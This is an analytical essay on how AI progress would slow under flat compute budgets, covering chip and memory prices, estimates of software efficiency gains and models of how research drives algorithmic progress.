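Rental prices react fastest. Until late 2025, owners had chips to spare and competed hard on price, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The price of an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the market had expected it to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. These figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some of these rentals.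 Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause of the industry-wide rise of about 30% in 2026.

Prices moved even faster for newer chips rented without a long commitment. The investor Tunguz reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in the spring of 2026.

Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median posted price in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour for GPUs released in 2020–2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. These medians are rough because the listings change from month to month and large customers seldom pay posted prices.

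A developer renting H100s at the March price got 28% less compute per dollar than it would have in October. If compute per dollar improves 1.49x a year, that loss cancels almost ten months of progress in chips. If a slump left owners with idle chips again, renters would probably regain much of the loss. Developers with the largest needs often sign contracts for four or five years, so they would have to wait longer to get the lower price, which would apply only to new contracts.

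Memory is an example of how demand affects the cost of building chips and servers. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and only three companies supply it. Epoch AI estimates that its share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Part of that increase came from putting more memory on each chip, not from higher prices. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as any H100 or H200.

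Ordinary server memory is clearer evidence of a price effect. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026) estimates that the cost of memory in a standard server rose from about $6,000–6,500 to about $16,000 over the same period. According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, higher component prices account for about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in capital expenditure for fiscal 2026. Epoch AI's 49% does not reflect these increases because its data end in 2025.

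Cheaper memory would lower the price of AI chips only modestly, because components account for roughly a quarter of that price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts component spending by the four leading American designers at $52 billion in 2025, while buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips. If the price of high-bandwidth memory fell by half and designers passed on the whole saving, chips would cost about 8% less.

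The other three-quarters pays for development, software, testing and sales, but much of it is profit, especially at Nvidia. So Nvidia has plenty of room to cut prices if customers stop competing for its chips. It would also face more competition, since Google has recently begun selling its own chips to outside customers. Sellers have used their pricing power when demand was strong. In the shortage of 2023 and 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, server makers greatly widened their margins, and in early 2026 they again raised prices by much more than their costs had risen.

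### Slower chip development would come later

The counterargument is that high chip prices now fund future chips. If Nvidia earned less, it would have less to spend on new designs. Its suppliers would also have less money and less reason to expand. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and for the lithography machines used in them. Those offers would presumably disappear in a slump.

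These effects would take years to reach buyers. Nvidia has replaced its leading AI chips about every two years, and a company that has already paid for most of a design has a strong reason to finish it. Chip factories also take years to build, so those already under construction would still add capacity after orders weakened. At first, that extra capacity would push prices down further.

The AI chip market would also still be very large if it stopped growing. Buyers spent about five times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2023. Nvidia began selling the GB200 in late 2024, so it must have done most of the design work when the market was far smaller. GPUs improved by about a third a year between 2006 and 2021, before AI chips were a $200 billion business. This suggests that chip development depends only weakly on AI spending, and that 1.3x a year is a plausible rate even after a deep cut in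 that spending. The rate could still fall lower, because later generations may be harder or more expensive to develop.

A price cut gives a one-time increase in the compute a dollar buys, while slower chip development lowers the growth rate every year. Suppose a slump makes chips 25% cheaper. The same money then buys 1.33 times as much compute, equal to about nine months of progress at 1.49x a year. If progress immediately slowed to 1.3x a year, developers on a flat budget would have less compute than they would have had without the slump after a little over two years. If the slowdown began only after two years, once chips already in development had reached the market, the gain would last about four years.

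## How fast software reduces the compute needed

On a flat budget, progress depends much more on software than on chips, but researchers know far less about how fast software improves. Estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from about 1.3x to 60x. If price-performance grows 1.49x a year, effective compute on a flat budget doubles about every 13 months at the lowest rate and in less than two months at the highest. The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things and partly because they have very little data.

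### Two ways to measure it

The simpler method is to pick a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. MIRI gives an example with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to 10^(12/7.5), or about 40x, a year.

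The newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It uses about as much compute per word as the older model, but it writes many more words, so it takes more compute to run. This extra compute offsets some of what Alibaba saved in training, and the 40x figure doesn't include it.

A comparison over a longer period gives a much lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, an exam of about 16,000 questions. Epoch AI converted the higher score into a compute saving by looking at how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. This shows roughly how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, and it gives a saving of 2x to 5x a year. Over five years that compounds to a total saving of between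 32x and about 3,000x, which is a hundredfold range.

The second method makes this conversion for many models at once, with a statistical model of compute, date and score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

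capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they used families of models that Meta trained with the same data and methods but different amounts of compute, so that b stays the same within each family. Three families gave an average k of 0.168. With k known, they could calculate b for every other model whose compute they knew, and among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year.

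To gain 0.297 units of capability from compute alone, a developer would have to raise the natural logarithm of compute by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. That means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6, so software efficiency grew about 6x a year. Ho and colleagues also calculate that if training compute stopped growing, software would still add around 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with the 0.55 the frontier has actually gained.

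### What the studies found

The early estimates were fairly low. The 44-fold reduction in compute that Hernandez and Brown found over seven years works out to 1.7x a year. Epoch AI later found that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halves every nine months, a reduction of 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of progress in image classification to better algorithms, about as much to compute, and the remaining 10% to larger datasets.

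The compute that language models need for a given performance is usually said to fall 3x a year, a figure that comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7x a year, with an interval of about 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives roughly 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. But when Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer data, the interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x. Whitfill and colleagues' work on time horizons also implies a central rate close to 3x.

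Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6x a year is no more precise, because their value of k depends on only 12 models. With k from the Llama 2 family, the rate is 4x, and with k from Llama 3.1, it is 20x. They also tried other methods on the same data. Estimating k from all models with known compute gave 2.7x, but this probably understates software progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from software to compute. A standard regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20x, but compute and software have grown together so steadily that a regression can hardly separate their effects. The simpler method, applied at ten levels of capability, gave estimates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

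MIRI used only the simpler method, with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16x a year for the median level, and almost 60x a year on an average weighted towards the levels with better data. The reduction was 2x a year at one level and 30,000x at another, so neither summary deserves much confidence. A critic objected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Without them, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. MIRI's own best guess, after considering other studies, is 20x a year.

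The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is much lower. It pools four earlier results and gives a growth rate of 0.92, or 2.5x a year. Because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, it relies mainly on *The Price of Progress*, which is about the compute needed to use a model. In that study, the cost of reaching a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2x a year for openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

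| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | First stage of training, 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Compute for using open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, distilled ones left out | 6x | 1x to 50x |
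| MIRI | Catching up with a known capability, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | best guess 20x, 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Best guess for all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate, mainly for using models | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

A developer trying to match an existing model has advantages over the one that built it. It knows the goal is possible, may know something about the methods, and can use the existing model to produce training data. MIRI therefore presents its figures as a measure of catch-up, not of progress at the frontier.

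Distillation, in which one model learns from another, can save a lot of compute in a single step, but the first model has to be trained too. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute, a 33-fold gain in efficiency if BERT's own training is left out. Training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Synthetic data, which is training material that AI models write, often relies on a larger model in the same way. Distillation is probably less useful at the frontier, but Anson Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

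It is unclear how much of the difference between the estimates comes from distillation. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their estimate fell only from 6x to 5x. But developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the original sample may also have contained some distilled models.

Differences between companies can also look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training compute. If a month of software progress explained that gap, the compute needed would be falling by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient training methods than xAI. The simpler method of estimating progress is especially prone to this error. If the first model to reach a score is inefficient, the starting point for compute is high,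 and the next company's ordinary training run looks like a large software improvement.

### Better data and better algorithms

GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, software efficiency would have improved nearly a million-fold between them, but their algorithms aren't that different. Ho thinks most of the gain came from better data. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. Now they filter and rewrite their data, generate more of it with AI, and aim it at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay heavily for data. Surge AI, one of their suppliers, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Ho isn't sure data explains everything, though, since some studies that try to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

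*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, goes further. It argues that core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 1.3x a year, apart from two huge advances. These were the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and learning to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. The post estimates that one important later idea, activating only part of a model for each word, reduced the compute needed by perhaps 2x to 3x, and that five other well-known changes together reduced it by less than 1.5x.

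The post checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The post suggests that cheaper hardware could explain 6x of this, better algorithms 5x, better use of the chips 2.5x and better data 8x. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses that were chosen to fit the total by someone who says he is not an expert. If they are right, better algorithms and data together cut the cost 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7x a year. Including better use of the chips raises that to 1.9x.

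*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence for slow progress. It uses results from about 7,000 versions of models to estimate roughly the best score a developer can reach on each of six benchmarks with a given amount of compute in the first stage of training. On four of the six, the limits fitted to older models also held for newer ones. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If software had cut the compute needed for every kind of task by a factor of three each year, the limits should have risen clearly on all six. The savings may therefore be concentrated in the skills that developers have worked on hardest, although a benchmark can't show much improvement if the best models already score near the maximum.

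Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves by about 4x a year, which would be 16,000-fold over seven years. The sceptical post also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and finds them harder to coordinate, so they run at only 40% of their peak speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. They may well regard this as a 1.5x improvement in efficiency, but the estimated compute of the run already includes it, because that estimate counts the larger number of chips running at 60%. Multiplying the growth in compute by the engineers' 1.5x would overstate progress.

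Under a flat budget, the distinction between data and algorithms matters mainly because data costs money. If a developer freezes only the budget for its largest run, it can still buy more and better data each year. If it freezes all its research spending, it has to pay for data from the same budget as chips and salaries, and some of the measured gains might shrink.

### Unmeasured training and unequal labs

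Most of these studies cover pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Some of the largest recent gains came from post-training, the later stages, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would. It also cites a 2023 study in which individual post-training techniques usually matched the effect of 5 to 30 times more training compute. These estimates don't give a yearly rate, because combining the gains requires knowing how much they overlap.

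The missing data can bias an estimate in either direction. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers only pre-training, so its 3x is probably too low for recent models. Studies that use the scores of finished models tend to err in the other direction, because they include the gains from post-training but usually omit the compute it used, and so attribute to software some gains that came from more compute. MIRI thinks post-training accounts for under 10% of total compute for most models in its data, but Grok 4 used a great deal of post-training compute. Developers also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

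Parker Whitfill, one of the researchers behind the work on time horizons, has raised a more basic objection to the statistical method. The model in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time. If labs with less compute tend to have better methods, their models will perform almost as well as much larger ones. The method will then underestimate how much compute helps and attribute some of the gains from compute to software. If labs with more compute have the better methods, it will underestimate the gains from software.

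Whitfill says the true growth rate could, in the worst case, be nine times slower than the estimate. This must refer to the logarithmic growth rate, since dividing a factor of 3 by nine would mean that software was getting worse. At a ninth of that rate, an estimate of 3x a year would fall to 1.13x. Such an extreme error seems unlikely, because comparisons that don't rely on this assumption, such as gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3, also point to savings of several times a year. But the objection means the narrower published intervals are too narrow.

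### Which rate to use

If spending on the largest runs stays flat, the relevant rate is how fast software raises the capability those runs reach with the same compute. The 3x estimate for pre-training and the 6x estimate from Ho and colleagues come closest to measuring this, but the first leaves out post-training and the second relies on very few models. Ho's later best guess of 10x includes all training, but it is a judgement that he says might change from one day to the next.

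A central value of 3x a year therefore seems reasonable but somewhat cautious, with 2x to 10x as a plausible range. If software reduces the compute needed by 6x a year, effective compute doubles every 2.4 months while spending per run grows 3.5x a year. If that spending stops growing, the doubling time rises to 3.8 months, which is 1.6 times as long. At 1.3x a year, it would rise from 4.3 months to almost 13, or 2.9 times as long, but that rate leaves out the gains from better data and post-training. All of these figures assume that the savings continue when runs stop growing. This may be too optimistic because past gains mostly favoured large runs, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

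The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how quickly it gets cheaper to train a model to an existing level of capability. It also matters to governments that want to know how soon a small group could train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses that problem and cites estimates of the rate from 3x to 60x a year. With MIRI's best guess of 20x and chips improving 1.49x a year, the cost of reaching an existing level falls about 30x a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then match today's frontier in about eight months, instead of the year and a half calculated in the first section with software improving 3x a year.

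*The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of using a model at a fixed level of capability falls 5x to 10x a year. MIRI calculates that the price per token, the unit of text by which developers charge, falls about 82x a year, but newer models often produce many more tokens per answer. The 5x to 10x estimate accounts for those extra tokens. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the 5x to 10x fall. The sceptical post argues that most of the remaining 3x comes from distillation, in which small models learn from large ones and so improve as the large ones get better.

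If the largest budgets stopped growing, developers could still learn from those existing large models, so the cost of matching them would probably keep falling quickly for some time. The leaders would also have a smaller head start. A developer with a tenth of the budget needs eight months to match today's frontier. At the rates in the first section, the leader's effective compute grows 6.4-fold in that time if its budget keeps growing, but only 2.8-fold if its budget is flat.

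## Whether software gains depend on growing compute

The flat-budget figures so far are mostly based on the assumption that software keeps improving as fast as it does now. Capping only the largest run could slow software progress, because some apparent software gains may come from bigger runs. Freezing all research spending would also slow the growth of experiments.

### Methods that save more in larger runs

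According to Epoch AI's statistical study, pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small modern language model, undid known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the improvements saved little compute. For example, a better way of encoding each word's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17.

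Even these figures are too high. Multiplying the separate gains together predicts a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the standard 2012 design, but when the two were trained side by side, the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a *Model T* engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping one part at a time makes each part look too important. They then included published estimates for three improvements they did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that activate only some of their parts for each word). This brought the total to 76x, which leaves a gap of about 290x to explain.

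Their explanation is that a few inventions save more as runs grow. The main one is the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest fell with compute C along a power law:

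loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4x for every tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI reads the original results as a gain of 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. (The 7.9x above is the revised figure for roughly the smaller scale.) Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest runs of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as the Chinchilla rule, cuts it by another 3.7x, and everything else by 2.6x. The combined gain is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

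The older statistical model could not represent such an effect because it gave the Transformer a fixed gain of about 7x. Epoch AI described that gain as 20% of all progress over nine years, on a logarithmic scale. In the new account, the Transformer's share is 72%.

If this is right, a developer can appear to make software progress without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that use the same methods but ever more compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against slightly older Transformers.

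Other work also suggests that the largest gains need scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by about 3.5x in tests on a model with 165 million parameters. It puts the gain from the Transformer at 10x to 50x or more, but only in large runs. However, Josephson's team judged which methods need scale partly by whether small models or only large ones used them, and didn't test the methods at several scales.

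### What a fixed amount of compute would have delivered

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses two figures from the original version of the experiments to compare software progress with and without growth in training compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months. If compute had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

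The period over which these gains occurred is doubtful. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments, spreads the same 155x over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58x a year, a doubling time of 18 months. Epoch AI converts the gain at frontier scale into 2.23x a year, a doubling time of a little over 10 months. Over any common period, though, the growth rate with fixed compute is about half the rate at frontier scale, because the logarithm of 155 is about half the logarithm of 21,400.

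The NanoGPT speedrun also provides some direct evidence on progress at a fixed scale. In this public competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. Gundlach finds that the operations needed to train such a model fell 1.61x a year between 2019 and 2026. He calls the match with 1.58x suspiciously close, and the two sources do disagree over the period they share, 2019 to 2023. The experiments imply a total gain of 2.85x for those years, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. Some speedrun tricks probably wouldn't work on larger models, and competitors may have tuned their entries to the benchmark.

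The speedrun keeps the training data fixed. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would add roughly another factor of ten over the period, bringing the total to about 2.2x a year. On a flat budget, effective compute would double every 9.6 months if software improved 1.6x a year, and every 7.0 months if it improved 2.2x. Software progress that doesn't depend on scale is therefore slower than the 3x in the base case, but still substantial.

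### A freeze today is different from a freeze at 10¹⁸ FLOP

Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 million times as much as the 10¹⁸ FLOP runs in Forethought's comparison. A developer that had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP since 2017 would have missed most of the compute savings that the Transformer brings in large runs. But a developer that freezes its budget now would keep the savings it already has and miss only their further growth.

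New ideas would also bring larger gains during a freeze at today's scale than they did at smaller scales. Forethought puts the Transformer's gain at about 91x at the scale of 2017, when it appeared, and the gain has grown a great deal since. If researchers found something comparable during a freeze, they would get the larger gain immediately. Forethought also argues that each new scale makes a new set of methods useful, and that researchers take time to work through them. A freeze would therefore leave some methods still to be found, though presumably fewer as time passed.

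But the 155x comes almost entirely from one invention, the Transformer. There may not be a comparable invention in the next eight years, and without one, progress at fixed compute would be much slower than the historical rate. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion because most other improvements were small.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer caps the budget of its largest run while its experiments keep growing. Suppose also that software now improves 3x a year and that half of that growth rate comes from scaling up existing methods. Better chips still increase the capped run's compute by 1.49x a year, so the half that depends on scale continues at 24% of its old pace. Software then improves about 2.0x a year, and effective compute doubles every 7.7 months instead of every 5.6 months as in the independent model.

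Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of all gains up to 2023 to inventions that depend on scale. Using that share in the same calculation gives 10.9 months. That result is too pessimistic as a central case, because the 88% includes savings the Transformer already produced in small runs. It is closer to what would happen if no important new architecture appeared.

How much to subtract also depends on where the software estimate comes from. The 3x-a-year figure is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so it includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Transformers' growing advantage afterwards. Ho and colleagues' 6x figure is based on recent models, with the value of extra compute estimated from families of Transformers. The advantage over LSTMs can't inflate this figure, but newer methods that depend on scale still could.

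### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extends their curve by more than five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues test the effect of making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total gain by 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x if they keep the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17x to 2,160,000x if they change only the exponents. The narrower range is more sensible because it fits the measurements, and it corresponds to a gain of between 1.75x and 2.6x a year.

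The results have also changed since the conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reported a total gain of 6,930x, about twice the current 3,360x. The 21,400x in Forethought's comparison would probably be lower today as well, but halving a gain of that size would lower its yearly growth rate by only about 7%.

The LSTM curve is the weakest part. Other researchers have measured how Transformers scale and mostly found exponents close to 0.093, but hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and the same effort might have given LSTMs a steeper curve. The 22,000x from the statistical study is also very uncertain, so the fact that the theory nearly reproduces it is only weak evidence for the theory.

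Some evidence suggests that the experiments understate the effect. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each word, as a 2x saving in compute at every scale. Forethought cites one study that estimates the saving at 7x for runs of 10²² FLOP and another that estimates it at 20x for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the saving grows with compute.

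The effect is least certain in post-training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct solutions, so the model has to find some before it can learn anything, and small models often fail to. Forethought thinks it likely that these methods depend strongly on scale, but nobody has measured how their gains change with it. Improvements to data can become more or less valuable as compute grows. One study cited by Forethought finds that filtering data helps in small runs but helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

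The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size. If only the largest run is capped, a doubling time somewhat above 5.6 months seems more likely than one of exactly 5.6 months.

### Finding new methods takes compute

Methods that help only at large scale are also hard to discover with small experiments. A new architecture that cuts compute 100-fold in a large run may save almost nothing in a small one, so a researcher with few chips would reasonably discard it. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas do the opposite, looking good at small scale and failing at large scale. Larger experiments make researchers less likely to discard good methods or pursue bad ones.

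Whitfill and colleagues describe the link between experiments and progress with an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ gives the return on experiments. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the growth rate of A, and if λ is smaller, some of the extra experiments are wasted. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find, with each doubling of A dividing its growth rate by 2^β.

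To see where this leads, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of software, which we can call g, and the right side becomes A^(−β) × E^λ. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth rate of g = λ × (growth rate of E) − β × g

If g is high, the second term outweighs the first and g falls. If g is low, it rises. It settles where the two terms are equal:

g = (λ/β) × (growth rate of E)

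Software thus improves at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute, not to its level. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so even a developer with a huge stock of chips finds fewer and fewer of them if it keeps running the same number of experiments.

### A flat research budget in the proportional model

To work out what happens when a developer holds its whole research budget flat, we start with the base case, in which compute grows 5.2x a year (a continuous growth rate of 1.65) and software grows 3x a year (a rate of 1.10). If experiment compute has grown as fast as training compute, λ/β is 1.10/1.65, or about 0.67.

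With a flat budget, compute grows only because chips improve, at a rate of 0.399, which is 24% of the old rate. Software growth eventually falls to 24% of its old rate too, from 1.10 to 0.265, so software improves only 1.3x a year. The two rates sum to 0.664, so effective compute doubles every 12.5 months, compared with every 5.6 months in the independent model and every 3.0 months at present.

In the independent model, faster software progress reduced the effect of a freeze. Here it doesn't, because software progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth. The doubling time becomes 4.1 times as long however fast software is improving now. It rises from 3.5 to 14.7 months if software now improves 2x a year, and from 2.1 to 8.7 months if it improves 10x a year.

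Chip progress matters much more if software gains depend on growing compute, because it then sets the pace of software as well. If price-performance improves 1.3x a year instead of 1.49x, effective compute doubles every 19 months. In the independent model, the same change added about two weeks to the doubling time.

These figures apply only if the whole research budget is flat. If the developer caps its largest run but lets experiment compute keep growing 5.2x a year, software stays at 3x under the equation and effective compute still doubles every 5.6 months. Whitfill and colleagues mostly use a simpler formula based on total research compute, which works when training and experiment compute grow together but can give misleading results when they don't. If final runs take 10% of research compute, capping them barely changes the total, and the simpler formula gives a doubling time of 3.3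 months. Applying the correction in the paper's appendix brings the result back to 5.6 months.

The savings that come with scale would lengthen the 5.6 months, as calculated above, but they don't change the long-run 12.5 months. If growth in all research compute slows to 24% of its old rate, both sources of software progress also slow to 24% of their old rates, however much each contributes.

### The slowdown takes years

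Software progress would slow gradually after budgets stopped growing, as ideas became harder to find and experiment compute didn't grow enough to compensate. At first, researchers would have as much compute for experiments as before, and ideas would be no harder to find, so software would keep improving at the same rate.

The equation for g also gives the timing. It is easier to solve for 1/g, which approaches its new level exponentially. If s is the growth rate of software as a share of its old rate, and the long-run share is 0.241, then t years after the freeze

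s = 0.241 / (1 − 0.759 × e^(−0.399λt))

With λ = 1, the exponential term is 1/1.49^t. After one year the formula gives 0.241 / (1 − 0.759/1.49), or 49%. The table shows the later years and also includes the growth of compute.

| Time since the freeze | Software growth, share of old rate | Software improves | Effective compute doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 3.0x a year | 5.6 months |
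| 1 year | 49% | 1.7x a year | 8.9 months |
| 2 years | 37% | 1.5x a year | 10.4 months |
| 3 years | 31% | 1.4x a year | 11.2 months |
| Long run | 24% | 1.3x a year | 12.5 months |

Over the first three years, effective compute grows about 16-fold, compared with 89-fold in the independent model and about 3,800-fold if budgets had kept growing. If software progress had slowed immediately to its long-run rate, effective compute would have grown 7-fold. The delay before software progress slows therefore adds the equivalent of a little over a year of progress at the slow pace.

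Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because, they say, software approaches its long-run rate with a half-life of months, and a slowdown in compute makes the half-life only slightly longer. With λ = 1, the half-life is about 5 months at the present growth of compute, as they say, but it is 21 months on a flat budget, because the speed of adjustment depends on how fast compute grows. Ignoring the transition is therefore reasonable for a mild slowdown but not for a complete freeze.

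The value of λ is a guess. If λ/β stays the same, λ doesn't affect the long-run rate, but halving it doubles the time each stage of the slowdown takes. With λ = 0.5, software growth falls to 49% of its old rate after two years instead of one. The slowdown comes later still for developers that own their chips, because their stock of compute keeps growing quickly for a few years after purchases level off.

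### Adding the researchers

So far, experiment compute is the only input to research. That is obviously too simple, since someone has to choose the experiments and interpret them. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with a combination of experiment compute and research staff L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

By the same steps as before, software settles at a growth rate of

(λ/β) × [(1 − α) × (growth rate of E) + α × (growth rate of L)]

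They take α ≈ 0.67 and λ/β ≈ 0.95 from estimates for OpenAI that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. With these values, growth in staff counts twice as much as growth in experiment compute. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year, a continuous growth rate of 0.47 a year.

From this they calculate that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the model without staff. The rates used here give nearly the same result. At present, software grows at 0.95 × (0.33 × 1.65 + 0.67 × 0.47), or 0.82, and compute adds 1.65, for a total of 2.47. If compute growth halves to 0.83 and hiring continues, the total falls to 1.38, a reduction of 44%.

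Hiring more staff makes so little difference because compute drives the training run directly and still supplies a third of the input to research. Hiring adds only to the rest of that input.

Even if the budget stays flat, software improves about 1.5x a year and effective compute doubles every 10.1 months, as long as staff keep growing 1.6x a year.

But salaries come out of the research budget too. If staff and spending both stop growing, software improves only 1.13x a year and the doubling time is 15.9 months. This is slower than in the model without staff, because chips get better every year at the same price and the model with staff includes no similar improvement for people.

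| What drives software | Doubling time now | Doubling time on a flat budget | Flat budget compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff (independent model) | 3.0 months | 5.6 months | 1.8 times as long |
| Experiment compute alone | 3.0 months | 12.5 months | 4.1 times as long |
| Compute and staff, hiring continues | 3.4 months | 10.1 months | 3.0 times as long |
| Compute and staff, hiring stops | 3.4 months | 15.9 months | 4.7 times as long |

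The last two rows start from a slower pace because the OpenAI parameters imply that software now improves 2.3x a year, not 3x. Raising λ/β to 1.28 restores the 3x pace and gives doubling times on a flat budget of 8.6 months with hiring and 14.7 months without it.

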